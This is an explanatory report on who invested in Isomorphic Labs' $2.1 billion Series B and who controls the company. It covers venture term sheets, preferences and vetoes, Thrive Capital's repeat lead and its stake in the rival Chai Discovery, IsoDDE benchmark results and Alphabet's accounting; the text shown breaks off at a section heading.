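# The investors behind Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion Series B and who controls the company

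## The company, its three funding rounds and how such rounds work

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that designs medicines with AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in November 2021 to build on AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold came from DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, and DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also took charge of the new company. He offered to lead it only for its "initial phase" (Isomorphic Labs, 2021; Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). Five years later he still runs it, with Max Jaderberg, another DeepMind researcher, as president. Isomorphic Labs (2022) described itself as a subsidiary of Alphabet and one of its "bets".

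The company's main asset is the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, a proprietary set of AI models. Making a drug takes more than knowing a protein's shape, so IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a candidate molecule will bind to its target and looks for undiscovered binding sites. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on the hardest cases of one benchmark. Eli Lilly and Novartis have paid to use it since January 2024, Johnson & Johnson since January 2026, and, according to Isomorphic Labs' *Partnerships* page, MSD (known as Merck in the United States) since November 2026. No Isomorphic drug has entered human trials. In January 2026 Hassabis expected the first trials by the end of the year. In November he would not give an updated target, and said only that regulatory submissions were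 on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*).

### The three rounds

Investors have nonetheless put $7.7 billion into the company in under twenty months. The details below come from the company's own press releases on the first round (Isomorphic Labs, 2025), the Series B (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and the Series C (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

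| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First external round ("Series A") | 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
| Series B | 12 May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| Series C | 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, several unnamed new investors, Alphabet, Thrive Capital, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
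| Total | | $7.7 billion | | |

Thrive is an American venture capital firm. GV and CapitalG are investment firms that Alphabet funds. MGX is one of Abu Dhabi's state-backed investors. Temasek belongs to the government of Singapore, and the Sovereign AI Fund belongs to the British government.

In its 2025 release, the company called this its first external funding round, not a Series A. The press uses "Series A" because the company named the next round Series B. The round is dated 31 March 2025, so accounts that place it in April or May are wrong. Only one of its three investors, Thrive, was external to Alphabet, since Alphabet already owned the business and GV invests Alphabet's money. By May 2026, four of the seven investors (Thrive, MGX, Temasek and the British fund) came from outside Alphabet.

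The Series B raised £1.55 billion, the largest private financing a UK biotech company had ever secured, and made up about three-quarters of the venture capital that UK biotech raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026). Analysts quoted by BioSpace ranked it the second-largest in the industry's history, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022, but the Series C later exceeded both.

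### How a private round works

A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange has no market price, so somebody has to negotiate one. This is the lead investor's job. The lead examines the business and offers a term sheet, a short document with the price and the main conditions. In the British template, the BVCA's *Indicative Term Sheet*, the lead states how much its own funds will provide, leaves room for others to invest alongside, and proposes a pre-money valuation, meaning the value of the company before the new money arrives. (The BVCA is the trade body for British private investors, since renamed UK Private Capital.)

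Most of a term sheet is not legally binding. According to Hron (2023) in *Negotiating Your First Term Sheet*, a lawyer's guide for founders, the usual exception is a clause that requires the company to keep the terms confidential and to stop seeking competing offers from investors, typically for 45 or 60 days. During that period, the lead investor can check the company's claims, and either side may reopen the terms.

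In a hypothetical example, a parent company owns all 8 million of a firm's ordinary shares. The firm wants to raise £20 million, and a lead investor agrees that it is worth £80 million before the new investment, or £10 a share. The lead investor puts in £12 million, and two smaller investors put in £5 million and £3 million at the same price and on the same terms. Together, the three investors are called the syndicate.

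Lawyers now turn the term sheet into contracts. The standard British set, in UK Private Capital's *Model Documents For Early Stage Investments*, includes a subscription agreement for the share purchase, a shareholders' agreement for the promises that the owners and the company make to one another, and articles of association, which are the company's constitution. At closing, the investors pay and the company issues them 2 million new shares. Its post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is £100 million. The parent still has its 8 million shares, but there are now 10 million in all, so its holding has fallen from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution.

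An investor's stake can gain value even as its percentage falls. If the firm does well and a year later sells 2.5 million more shares at £20, the parent's holding drops to 64% and the first lead investor's from 12% to 9.6%, but the lead investor's stake rises in value from £12 million to £24 million. An investor that wants to keep its percentage has to buy again, and Hron lists the right to buy a proportionate share of future rounds among the standard terms. All of Isomorphic's earlier investors bought again in November 2026, but whether each bought enough to keep its percentage is not public.

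### What makes the new shares "preferred"

Venture investors almost always take preferred shares, which carry contractual rights that ordinary shares lack. After price, the most important term is the liquidation preference, which is the right to be paid before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company or it closes down. In the most common version, the investor can either get its original investment back or convert to ordinary shares and take a percentage of the proceeds.

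If a buyer pays £50 million for the invented firm after its first round, the syndicate's 20% stake would bring it only £10 million, so it takes back its £20 million instead. The parent gets the other £30 million, which is 60% of the proceeds on 80% of the shares. If the price is £200 million, the syndicate converts and takes £40 million, and the preference makes no difference. The two choices are worth the same at £100 million, the post-money valuation. While a company's value keeps rising, the preference only protects investors against a later fall, but in a bad sale it can shift a lot of money to them from other shareholders.

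Preferred shares usually come with "anti-dilution" protection too, a confusing name, since it does nothing about ordinary dilution. It applies only when the company later sells shares more cheaply. The American template, NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), from the US venture capital association, has this formula:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

CP1 is the old conversion price, which starts out as the price the investor paid, and CP2 is the new one. A is the number of shares before the new issue, C is the number of new shares, and B is the number that the same money would have bought at the old price. If the invented firm runs into trouble after its first round and sells 2 million shares at £5, then A is 10 million, B is 1 million and C is 2 million, and the conversion price drops from £10 to about £9.17. Each preferred share now converts into about 1.09 ordinary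 shares, which gives the syndicate back a little of what it lost and reduces the parent's percentage stake.

### Ownership, votes, board seats and vetoes

An investor's percentage of the shares is a claim on money. It may not match the investor's power over the company, because the contracts allocate votes, board seats and vetoes separately.

Votes are often proportional to shareholdings. Under the NVCA template, preferred shares vote together with ordinary shares as if they had already converted, so the parent in the example has 80% of the votes after its first round and wins any general vote. But a company can also issue shares with extra votes or none, so an investor's percentage alone is not enough to determine how many votes it has.

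The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves large decisions. The company and its investors negotiate who gets seats. The invented firm might have five directors: three appointed by the parent, one by the lead investor and one independent. The two smaller investors would get none. Even a seat does not guarantee access to all of the company's information. Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents for early-stage investments* (2025) highlights a clause in the British templates that lets a board withhold or redact information from an investor's director where the investor's interests conflict with the company's.

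Vetoes are where a small holder can matter most. Lawyers call them protective provisions: a list of things the company may not do without the investors' consent. The NVCA's list includes

- selling or winding up the company
- changing its constitution
- issuing new shares that rank equal to or above the existing preferred shares
- paying dividends or buying back shares ahead of the preferred holders
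- borrowing above an agreed limit
- changing the size of the board.

In Britain too, investors now routinely expect such rights, and Lewis Silkin's *Who is looking out for the interests of the founders* (2026) calls the veto "standard".

Consent normally means the consent of a set percentage of the preferred shares, and that percentage determines who has a veto. In the invented firm, the lead holds 60% of the preferred shares. If the threshold is a simple majority, the lead decides alone and the other two investors have no veto. If the threshold is 80%, the investor that put in £5 million and holds a quarter of the preferred shares can alone block a sale of the whole company, although it owns 5% of the company and the parent owns 80%. Lewis Silkin warn founders about this outcome. The 5% holder can still only refuse, and cannot start a sale, choose the chief executive or redirect the research.

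A new round can change the balance of voting power again. After the second round in the example, there are 4.5 million preferred shares, and the first lead's share of them has fallen from 60% to about 27%. Under a simple majority, it loses its solo veto if all preferred shares vote as one class, but keeps it if each series votes separately. When a round has two leads, Hron adds, the parties typically set the threshold high enough for each lead to veto a forced conversion into ordinary shares, and the same threshold usually applies to the other investor consents. Isomorphic went from one lead to two in November 2026, so these details could well matter there, but its contracts are private.

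UK Private Capital's templates are best read as a list of terms that Thrive and the other investors might have asked for. UK Private Capital drafted them for Series A rounds, but Slaughter and May's *The BVCA's New Standard Form Model Documents* (2023) describes them as the basic framework for most British companies with institutional growth capital, until just before a stock market listing. The typical company in these documents has founders who need the money, whereas Isomorphic is backed by Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world, which could probably have refused terms that a start-up would have to accept.

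### What the company did not disclose in May 2026

In its Series B release, Isomorphic Labs named the lead investor and the six others and described what the money was for. It left out four details that would help readers work out who controls the company.

The first is the valuation, without which outsiders can't tell what fraction of the company $2.1 billion bought. At a hypothetical post-money valuation of $10 billion, the syndicate would have received 21% between them; at $30 billion, 7%. In November the press reported a valuation of about $50 billion, but that was for the Series C, and the company has not confirmed it.

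It also did not disclose how much each investor put in. A lead investor often contributes the most but does not have to, and Alphabet, GV and CapitalG could have supplied a small part of the $2.1 billion or most of it. The amount of money from outside Alphabet is therefore unknown.

It also did not mention share classes, board seats, or any vetoes investors might have with or instead of board seats. The new investors almost certainly received preferred shares, but this is an inference from near-universal practice. How many votes those shares carry and what preference they have are unknown.

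None of this is unusual for a private company, but it means readers can learn almost nothing about who controls Isomorphic Labs from the list of investors in the release.

### What the money is for

Isomorphic Labs said it would use the Series B money to further develop and deploy IsoDDE, move more drug programmes towards the clinic faster, and hire in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work across its offices in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts. It did not say how much would go to each of these three uses.

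The round is large mainly because drug programmes are expensive. In 2022 the company cited studies estimating that bringing one drug to market costs more than $2.5 billion and takes nearly a decade, and that only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval in the United States. By those estimates, the entire $2.1 billion Series B would not cover the average cost of one approved drug. Hassabis said in November 2026 that more than 20 programmes were under way. If 20 of them reached trials and succeeded at the historical rate, two or three would be approved. Isomorphic's central claim is that its models will beat those odds, but there is no clinical evidence yet either way.

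Income from partners covers little of this. Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, together about 4% of the Series B. The contracts could pay much more, up to $1.7 billion from Lilly and $1.2 billion from Novartis according to BioSpace, but those payments depend on milestones that Isomorphic may never reach.

Partners carry much of the expense of their own projects. In the Johnson & Johnson deal, Isomorphic does the computer design while Johnson & Johnson runs the experiments and takes the programmes forward (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The Merck agreement of November 2026 is similar, but Isomorphic may choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties (Morningstar, *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration*, 2026). With enough cash, it can keep more of the income from a successful drug. Isomorphic has no partner to pay for its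 own cancer and immunology programmes, and it must build its first clinical operation to run them.

Thrive and the other investors in the May 2026 round were therefore paying for a design engine and a team, before the company had named any molecule. BioSpace noted that this went against a trend among biotech investors towards companies with drugs already well into testing. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thought Isomorphic could ignore that trend because of Alphabet's backing and what he called its DeepMind "halo".

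## Thrive Capital: why it led twice

Thrive Capital negotiated the terms of that bet in 2025 and again in 2026. Joshua Kushner founded the New York venture capital firm about fifteen years ago, and it invests large sums in a small number of companies. In a Bloomberg profile carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the firm said it backs about a dozen new companies a year, at any stage from start-up to stock market listing, and makes larger investments as they grow. Bloomberg also estimated that about 90% of the capital in each Thrive fund goes into its fifteen largest investments, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Засновник Thrive Capital застеріг венчурних інвесторів від ейфорії навколо ШІ* (2026). Emily Zheng of PitchBook called this kind of concentration a high-risk strategy, best suited to large investors with plenty of capital.

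Thrive's newest fund, Thrive X, closed in early 2026 with more than $10 billion, twice the size of the previous fund. According to Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised on the fund, $1 billion is for early-stage companies and $9 billion is for growth-stage ones. Thrive plans to invest some of the money in life sciences. Reported totals for the assets Thrive manages vary. The total is about $50 billion in the February profile and $60 billion in Kushner's August letter to investors. The Next Web's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* gives $25 billion, but that figure is probably out of date.

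These numbers give a rough estimate of what Thrive could have paid for its Isomorphic shares. If fifteen companies take 90% of a $10 billion fund, each gets $600 million on average, which would have covered 29% of the Series B. To supply more than half of the $2.1 billion, Thrive would have had to commit over a tenth of its new fund to one round. That is possible, since it put about $1 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to torre.news' *Thrive Capital invested about $1 billion in OpenAI* (2026). Thrive could also have pooled other investors' money in a vehicle set up to buy into a single company, as it did for OpenAI in 2024. Neither Thrive nor Isomorphic has said which of Thrive's funds paid.

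It is normal for Thrive to lead more than one investment in the same company. It first bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion, then led a purchase of shares from existing holders at $86 billion, and led a new funding round in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Thrive had put about $1.3 billion into OpenAI by late that year. Thrive also bought more of SpaceX, Stripe and several other companies in late 2022 and 2023, when technology valuations had slumped and many investors were holding back. Leading a second round at Isomorphic fits this pattern, but that doesn't explain why Thrive chose Isomorphic in the first place.

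### What Kushner said each time

Kushner gave a statement for each of the company's press releases. In March 2025 he said that Thrive looks for "category-defining companies" to back with "singular conviction", and that Isomorphic had "earned a rare position" to define a new age of drug discovery and design. In May 2026 he repeated the phrase about a new age of drug discovery almost word for word, but gave slightly different grounds for Thrive's support. He said that Thrive's conviction "in the team" had deepened over the past year because of the team's progress in building a unified design engine.

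Thrive's first statement made a general claim about the company's position, while its second made a claim about people and a product. The change is easy to overstate, because Isomorphic Labs had already described its engine as "unified" in 2025 and neither statement mentions a drug, a trial date or a price. Companies write these releases to publicise a round, and investors don't use them to voice doubts. The statements show the reasons Thrive was willing to give in public, but they are weak evidence of how it decided.

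Max Jaderberg, the company's president, was more specific in the 2026 release, saying the engine had hit "key milestones" in the company's internal programmes and had found viable drug candidates at unprecedented speed. Thrive had been a shareholder for over a year by then and may well have seen the unpublished data behind that claim.

### Why Isomorphic went back to a known investor

Hassabis told Bloomberg that returning to Thrive was deliberate. "We didn't want to spend months road-showing," he said, in remarks relayed by Quartz. A roadshow is a series of meetings in which a company's managers present it to possible investors. Hassabis said he wanted to avoid one because it takes time and because his line of work requires discretion.

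Choosing Thrive again plausibly saved time. A new lead has to examine the science, the finances, the contracts with drug companies and the links with Alphabet before it can name a price. Thrive had done all this a year earlier, so it mainly needed to update its knowledge, and the lawyers could presumably work from the 2025 contracts. Hassabis also runs Google DeepMind, so months of investor meetings would have taken his attention away from both organisations. How much time the company saved is unclear, because nobody has said when the talks began. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) described advanced talks with Thrive already set to lead, and the announcement followed four days later.

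Discretion matters because a firm seriously bidding to lead the round will want to see confidential information. At Isomorphic this includes how IsoDDE works and which diseases its own programmes target. Hassabis wouldn't name the first drug or its disease even when announcing the round. A confidentiality agreement can stop a firm that declines to invest from sharing documents, but its partners will still remember some of what they read, and venture firms look at many competing companies.

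Hassabis's explanation covers only the choice of lead, however. Four of the seven investors in the Series B were new to the company, and three of those (MGX, Temasek and the British fund) had no connection to Alphabet. Each of the three must have seen some information about the company before investing. Investors that join on a lead's terms usually do less checking of their own, so the company probably disclosed less to each of them than it would have to a rival bidder for the lead.

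### What a repeat lead does to the price

The usual objection to the same investor leading twice is that no outsider sets the price. A new lead investor is only buying, so it wants a low price. An existing shareholder already owns shares in the company, so whether it wants a low price depends on how much of the new issue it buys.

In the invented firm from the previous section, the lead owns 12% after the first round, and the firm now wants to raise £50 million more. If the lead buys 12% of the new shares, it pays £6 million and still owns 12%, whether the price is £10 or £20 a share. The price doesn't matter to it, because whatever it overpays on the new shares it gains on the old ones. If it buys 60% of the new shares, it pays £30 million and ends up with 21.6% of the firm at £20 a share but 28% at £10. It therefore wants a low price, as a newcomer would. If it buys less than 12% of the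 new shares, it gains from a high price, at the expense of the investors who buy the rest.

Thrive probably falls into the middle case. It already held a stake from the $600 million round, and a lead investor normally takes a large share of the new round. That would have made it a real buyer in May, negotiating with a company whose main holder was Alphabet. This is an inference, since neither the size of Thrive's earlier stake nor the amount it invested in May is public. Thrive and Isomorphic did have separate lawyers. Gunderson Dettmer advised Thrive (*Thrive Capital Leads Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1 Billion Series B*, 2026), and Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised Isomorphic.

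Funds can have another motive for a high price. When a company sells new shares for more than the last ones, its earlier investors can report a paper gain, which helps them raise their next fund. Thrive has plenty of such gains, but Thrive X closed before the Isomorphic round, so a higher valuation in May came too late to help raise that fund.

The company gave up competition for the lead. Without a rival offer, Alphabet could not know whether another lead investor would have paid more, and the state investors could not know whether one would have insisted on a lower price. The state investors did accept the price, which is some evidence that it was reasonable, and Alphabet was rich enough to reject a bad one. The lack of a rival offer is therefore a smaller problem here than it would be at a start-up running out of cash. Outsiders cannot test the price directly because the May valuation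 is still unpublished.

### What Thrive could see between the rounds

Just over thirteen months passed between the two announcements, and in January 2026 Johnson & Johnson joined Eli Lilly and Novartis as a partner. Big drug companies employ thousands of chemists and can judge a design tool better than most investment firms can, so their willingness to sign is some evidence that Isomorphic's tool is good. It doesn't show that they think the tool is the best, because drug companies seem happy to try several suppliers at once. Lilly and Novartis have both also signed deals with a smaller competitor, Chai Discovery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models*.

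The most detailed public evidence was a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, which Isomorphic Labs published on 10 February 2026, three months before the round. It compares IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 (an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology), and older specialist methods. The figures below are from Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

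| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how a small molecule sits in a protein | Runs N' Poses, the cases least like the training data | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Predict how an antibody attaches to its target | 334 new pairs, share predicted with high accuracy | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Estimate how tightly a molecule binds | FEP+ 4, correlation | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
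| Estimate how tightly a molecule binds | OpenFE, correlation | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Estimate how tightly a molecule binds | CASP16 blind test, correlation | 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 |
| Find binding sites from the protein's sequence | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Find sites that are hidden until a molecule binds | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

FEP+ is a slow, physics-based method that simulates the forces between a molecule and a protein. Unlike IsoDDE, it needs a protein structure already worked out in the laboratory. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured values. P2Rank is a widely used open-source program for finding binding sites.

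The first row matters most for the investment case. A company that wants new drugs has to work on proteins and molecules unlike those in its training data, where AlphaFold 3 does badly. Doubling AlphaFold 3's success rate on these cases is a big step, though half of the predictions are still wrong. The antibody result is also strong, and rises to 59% when the system makes many more attempts at each case. The lead is thinner elsewhere. It is a hundredth of a point on OpenFE, and both programs score low on hidden sites.

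Isomorphic Labs also described a test on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. For about fifteen years, chemists knew of one main place where a drug could bind to it. A laboratory team then found a second, hidden site, and IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. The result is impressive, but both sites were already known, and the test, like the rest of the report, doesn't show whether a molecule is safe or works in a patient.

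Outside scientists were impressed and frustrated. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called the model "a major advance", on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, in a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He thought the model's results on unfamiliar molecules meant that the company had done something quite new, but added that "we know nothing of the details". The company has kept the method secret and the model closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

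They also disagreed about where the improvement came from, which is the important question for an investor. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' private structural data, and that nobody outside could tell how much this had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making gains with public data. Rivals will struggle to copy the advantage if it rests on data that only Isomorphic can get, but it could disappear within a few years if Corso is right. He already called IsoDDE's results a baseline "to match — but also to pass". Jaderberg answered that the system combines computing power, data and algorithms, which doesn't show how much each contributed. Thrive could have asked him for a fuller answer before it invested again, and presumably did.

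Isomorphic's record on human trials is less flattering. In January 2025 Hassabis told the Financial Times that the company hoped to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of that year, but no trial had begun by then. When the Series B was announced, the target was the end of 2026. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" about the earlier target and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had begun. Pre-clinical trials are the laboratory and animal tests done before a drug is tested on people.

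A slip of the tongue is possible, but two months after the interview, when Thrive first invested, Nicol-Schwarz (2025), in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $600m from Thrive Capital*, still gave clinical trials by the end of the year as the company's aim. In its own release that day, the company wrote of getting its programmes "into clinical development" and gave no date.

It is hard to say what the delay meant to Thrive. If Hassabis had meant pre-clinical work, Thrive probably knew the true schedule from the start and nothing had slipped. If he had meant human trials, Thrive led again despite a delay of at least a year. Either way, it did not wait for a trial to begin. Hassabis has offered investors a reason not to wait. In an interview with Garfinkle (2026) after the round, *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, he said the company does not measure itself "by one individual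 program" and declined to give a timeline. That is a fair description of a platform company, but it also means that a late or failed drug never has to count against the platform. The regulatory filings under way in November 2026 were for a cancer programme, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026).

### OpenAI, Chai Discovery and the conflict of interest

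Thrive is an odd partner for an Alphabet company because it is one of the main backers of OpenAI, Google's competitor. Bloomberg noted the connection in its headline about the first round, *Alphabet’s AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025). The tie grew closer in December 2025, when OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a separate vehicle that Thrive had set up to buy ordinary businesses such as accounting firms and bring AI into them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals*, 2025).

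OpenAI and Isomorphic sell different products, so this alone might not matter much. But Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, which builds Google's competitor to ChatGPT, and researchers at the two companies work together. They developed AlphaFold 3 jointly, and Isomorphic thanked Google DeepMind for its collaboration when it presented IsoDDE. An investor with good access to Isomorphic might therefore learn something about DeepMind's methods or plans.

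Chai Discovery is a more direct conflict. The San Francisco company, founded in 2024, builds AI models that predict and redesign how molecules interact. Thrive and OpenAI were among the leads of its first round, of about $30 million, according to Chai Discovery's *Announcing our first fundraise* (2024). The deal valued Chai at $150 million. Chai released Chai-1 at the same time, a structure prediction model that does much the same job as AlphaFold 3. Thrive led its first Isomorphic round less than seven months later.

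Thrive continued to invest in Chai, joining its $130 million round in December 2025 (Chai Discovery, *Series B*, 2025) and its $400 million round in July 2026, two months after the Isomorphic Series B. The July round valued Chai at $3.8 billion, and Chai's law firm, Fenwick, lists both Thrive and OpenAI as participants. Thrive and OpenAI therefore both own part of a company that competes with Isomorphic.

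Chai and Isomorphic compete in at least part of their business, though how closely is open to argument. Chai concentrates on antibodies and provides its models to drug companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma* (2026). Isomorphic also develops its own drugs, and much of its published work concerns small molecules. But antibody design was one of the main results in its IsoDDE report, and both companies have Lilly and Novartis as customers.

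This fits poorly with how Thrive describes itself. In the February 2026 profile, the firm presented itself as not investing in competing companies, unlike the many investors that had bought into both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Kushner told Bloomberg that Thrive picks a side and then stays on it, "ride or die". By then, Thrive had owned shares in both Isomorphic and Chai for almost a year. It may not regard them as competitors, or it may apply the rule only to its largest holdings. It has not explained this publicly.

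Venture firms used to avoid such overlaps. Private companies give their investors confidential information, and an investor with a board seat has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, which it can't easily do for two rivals at once. TechCrunch made this argument in an article that poweredbyai.app reposted as *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*. The taboo has since weakened. At least 95 investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026).

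The remaining safeguards are mostly negotiated. An investor can ask both companies for permission, as Sound Ventures did with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic before backing both. It can assign different partners to the two companies and keep their files separate. It can go without a board seat, or accept that the board may withhold sensitive papers from its director, as the British template allows. The company can also ask investors not to back its competitors. Messages from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit, reposted in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought his company was strong enough to ask new investors for a "soft promise" of this kind, which only a few companies ever get.

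With Alphabet behind it, Isomorphic could also have asked Thrive to promise not to invest in competitors. If it did, the promise must have made an exception for Chai or been very weak, because Thrive bought more Chai shares after each of its Isomorphic rounds. Thrive's first Chai investment was public knowledge in 2024, so Isomorphic presumably knew about it and accepted it when it chose Thrive. It is not publicly known what safeguards, if any, Isomorphic obtained in exchange.

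The overlap also weakens Hassabis's argument about discretion, because a shareholder in a direct competitor would be a strange choice if secrecy had been the main concern. The argument is stronger for the second round than for the first. By 2026 Thrive already knew a good deal about Isomorphic, so choosing a new lead would only have shared that information with another firm.

### Which reasons hold up

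Only two reasons for Thrive's second lead are on record. Hassabis said he wanted to save time and protect secrets, and Kushner said his conviction had deepened. Both men had an interest in how the round looked. Hassabis's reason is more convincing because it is specific and because admitting that he hadn't shopped around doesn't make the company look especially good. Kushner's conviction was at least real enough for Thrive to invest again, but its basis can only be inferred. The obvious candidates are the IsoDDE results, the Johnson & Johnson deal and internal data that outsiders haven't seen.

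Other explanations are inferences from Thrive's habits and position. The best supported is that Thrive was following its usual strategy of investing more in the companies it believes in, and had just raised $9 billion for growth-stage deals. The strategy and the fund are documented, but their link to this round is a guess.

Thrive may also have led the round to protect its first investment. A new lead investor could have demanded shares that get paid before the 2025 shares in a sale, and by leading, Thrive could help write those terms. It could have kept its percentage without leading, by buying its share of the round on another investor's terms. This motive is plausible for any early investor, but there is no direct evidence for it here.

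Thrive may have wanted a hedge against OpenAI, but this explanation is weaker because a general fall in AI valuations would probably hurt both holdings. Kushner has also said that he expects AI to transform "every important business vertical", which suggests he was increasing his exposure to AI rather than hedging it. There is some evidence for a hedge. A growing share of Thrive's paper gains depended on OpenAI, and in August 2026 Thrive disclosed that it was selling part of that stake. Isomorphic would also give it an interest in work that came out of OpenAI's main competitor.

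The company's reasons for staying with Thrive, its secret programmes and busy chief executive, still applied in November 2026. Even so, it chose two new investors to lead its $5 billion round, and Thrive joined as an ordinary participant. The round's size may partly explain the change, since $5 billion is about half of the Thrive X fund.

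## Alphabet, GV and CapitalG: one owner investing through three channels

Thrive led Isomorphic's first two rounds, negotiating with a company that Alphabet already owned and was also investing in. Three of the seven investors listed in the Series B were Alphabet itself and its funds GV and CapitalG.

### Who supplies the money and who decides

When Alphabet invests directly, it pays from the same cash it uses for data centres and acquisitions. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US financial regulator, shows $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, about 115 times the size of the Series B.

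GV began in 2009 as Google Ventures and mostly backs young companies. CapitalG began in 2013 as Google Capital and invests in larger, fast-growing ones. Both are part of Alphabet, though each has its own partners. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, a page for its shareholders, lists them among its "Other Bets", the group's businesses outside Google, alongside the driverless-car company Waymo. There is no sign that anyone other than Alphabet has money in the funds that bought Isomorphic's shares.

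In an ordinary venture fund, outside investors called limited partners supply the money, while the firm's own partners choose the investments and keep part of the profits. At GV and CapitalG, Alphabet supplies the money instead. It is less clear how freely the two firms' partners can choose investments, because Alphabet's list of its businesses does not cover who approves them. This hardly matters to most companies GV invests in, but it does matter to Isomorphic. Alphabet was Isomorphic's main shareholder and presumably had to agree to the sale of new shares, so GV could hardly have invested against Alphabet's wishes, though it could perhaps have declined to invest.

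The Series B release (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) provides slight evidence that GV made its own assessment. Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, spoke for the parent, and Krishna Yeshwant, a managing partner at GV, spoke separately for GV, while nobody spoke for CapitalG. Yeshwant praised the team and said its approach could produce medicines that "will be better understood earlier in the process".

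Neither Alphabet nor Isomorphic has publicly explained why the group invests through three channels in a company it already controls. One plausible reason is that a venture firm with medical specialists can examine a drug programme in ways a corporate finance department can't, and it may stay involved afterwards. The order in which the firms invested also fits their specialities, since GV joined in the first round and CapitalG only in the second, when the company was bigger.

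Pay could be another reason. If GV's partners keep part of the profit from their investments, as venture partners usually do, they have a personal interest in a fair price and a good outcome. Alphabet's executives have much less at stake in one small subsidiary. A longer list of investors also looks better in a press release. Isomorphic Labs counted CapitalG as a "new investor" and said the round had significantly expanded its "global capital base", although CapitalG's money came from Alphabet, which already owned the company.

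### How Alphabet reports Isomorphic

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025, places Isomorphic in Other Bets, the segment that combines all of Alphabet's non-Google businesses, so readers cannot see Isomorphic's revenue or losses separately. The segment lost $3.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, according to James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results* (2026).

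Alphabet reports Isomorphic within a segment, which implies that it consolidates the company, adding all of Isomorphic's income, costs and assets to its own even though outsiders own some of the shares. Under American accounting rules, a parent consolidates a company if it holds a majority of the votes. Without a majority, it must still consolidate the company if it directs the activities that matter most to the company's economic performance and is exposed to enough of its gains or losses. Alphabet would instead list a company it did not control among its investments.

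The annual report came out in February 2026, between Isomorphic's first two rounds. Alphabet seems to have continued consolidating Isomorphic after the Series B. The acquisitions and divestitures section of Alphabet's June report covers two purchases and one pending disposal, none of which is Isomorphic. Alphabet would probably have reported there if it had stopped consolidating a company that had just raised $2.1 billion. It is too early to tell whether the Series C changed the treatment, because that round closed after the period the report covers.

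Alphabet reports outsiders' stakes in the companies it consolidates as "noncontrolling interests". These rose from $3.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $7.1 billion in June 2026. The total covers every subsidiary with outside owners, with no separate figure for Isomorphic. It is also an accounting value, so dividing it by a company's valuation would not give a percentage stake.

### How much of the money came from outside

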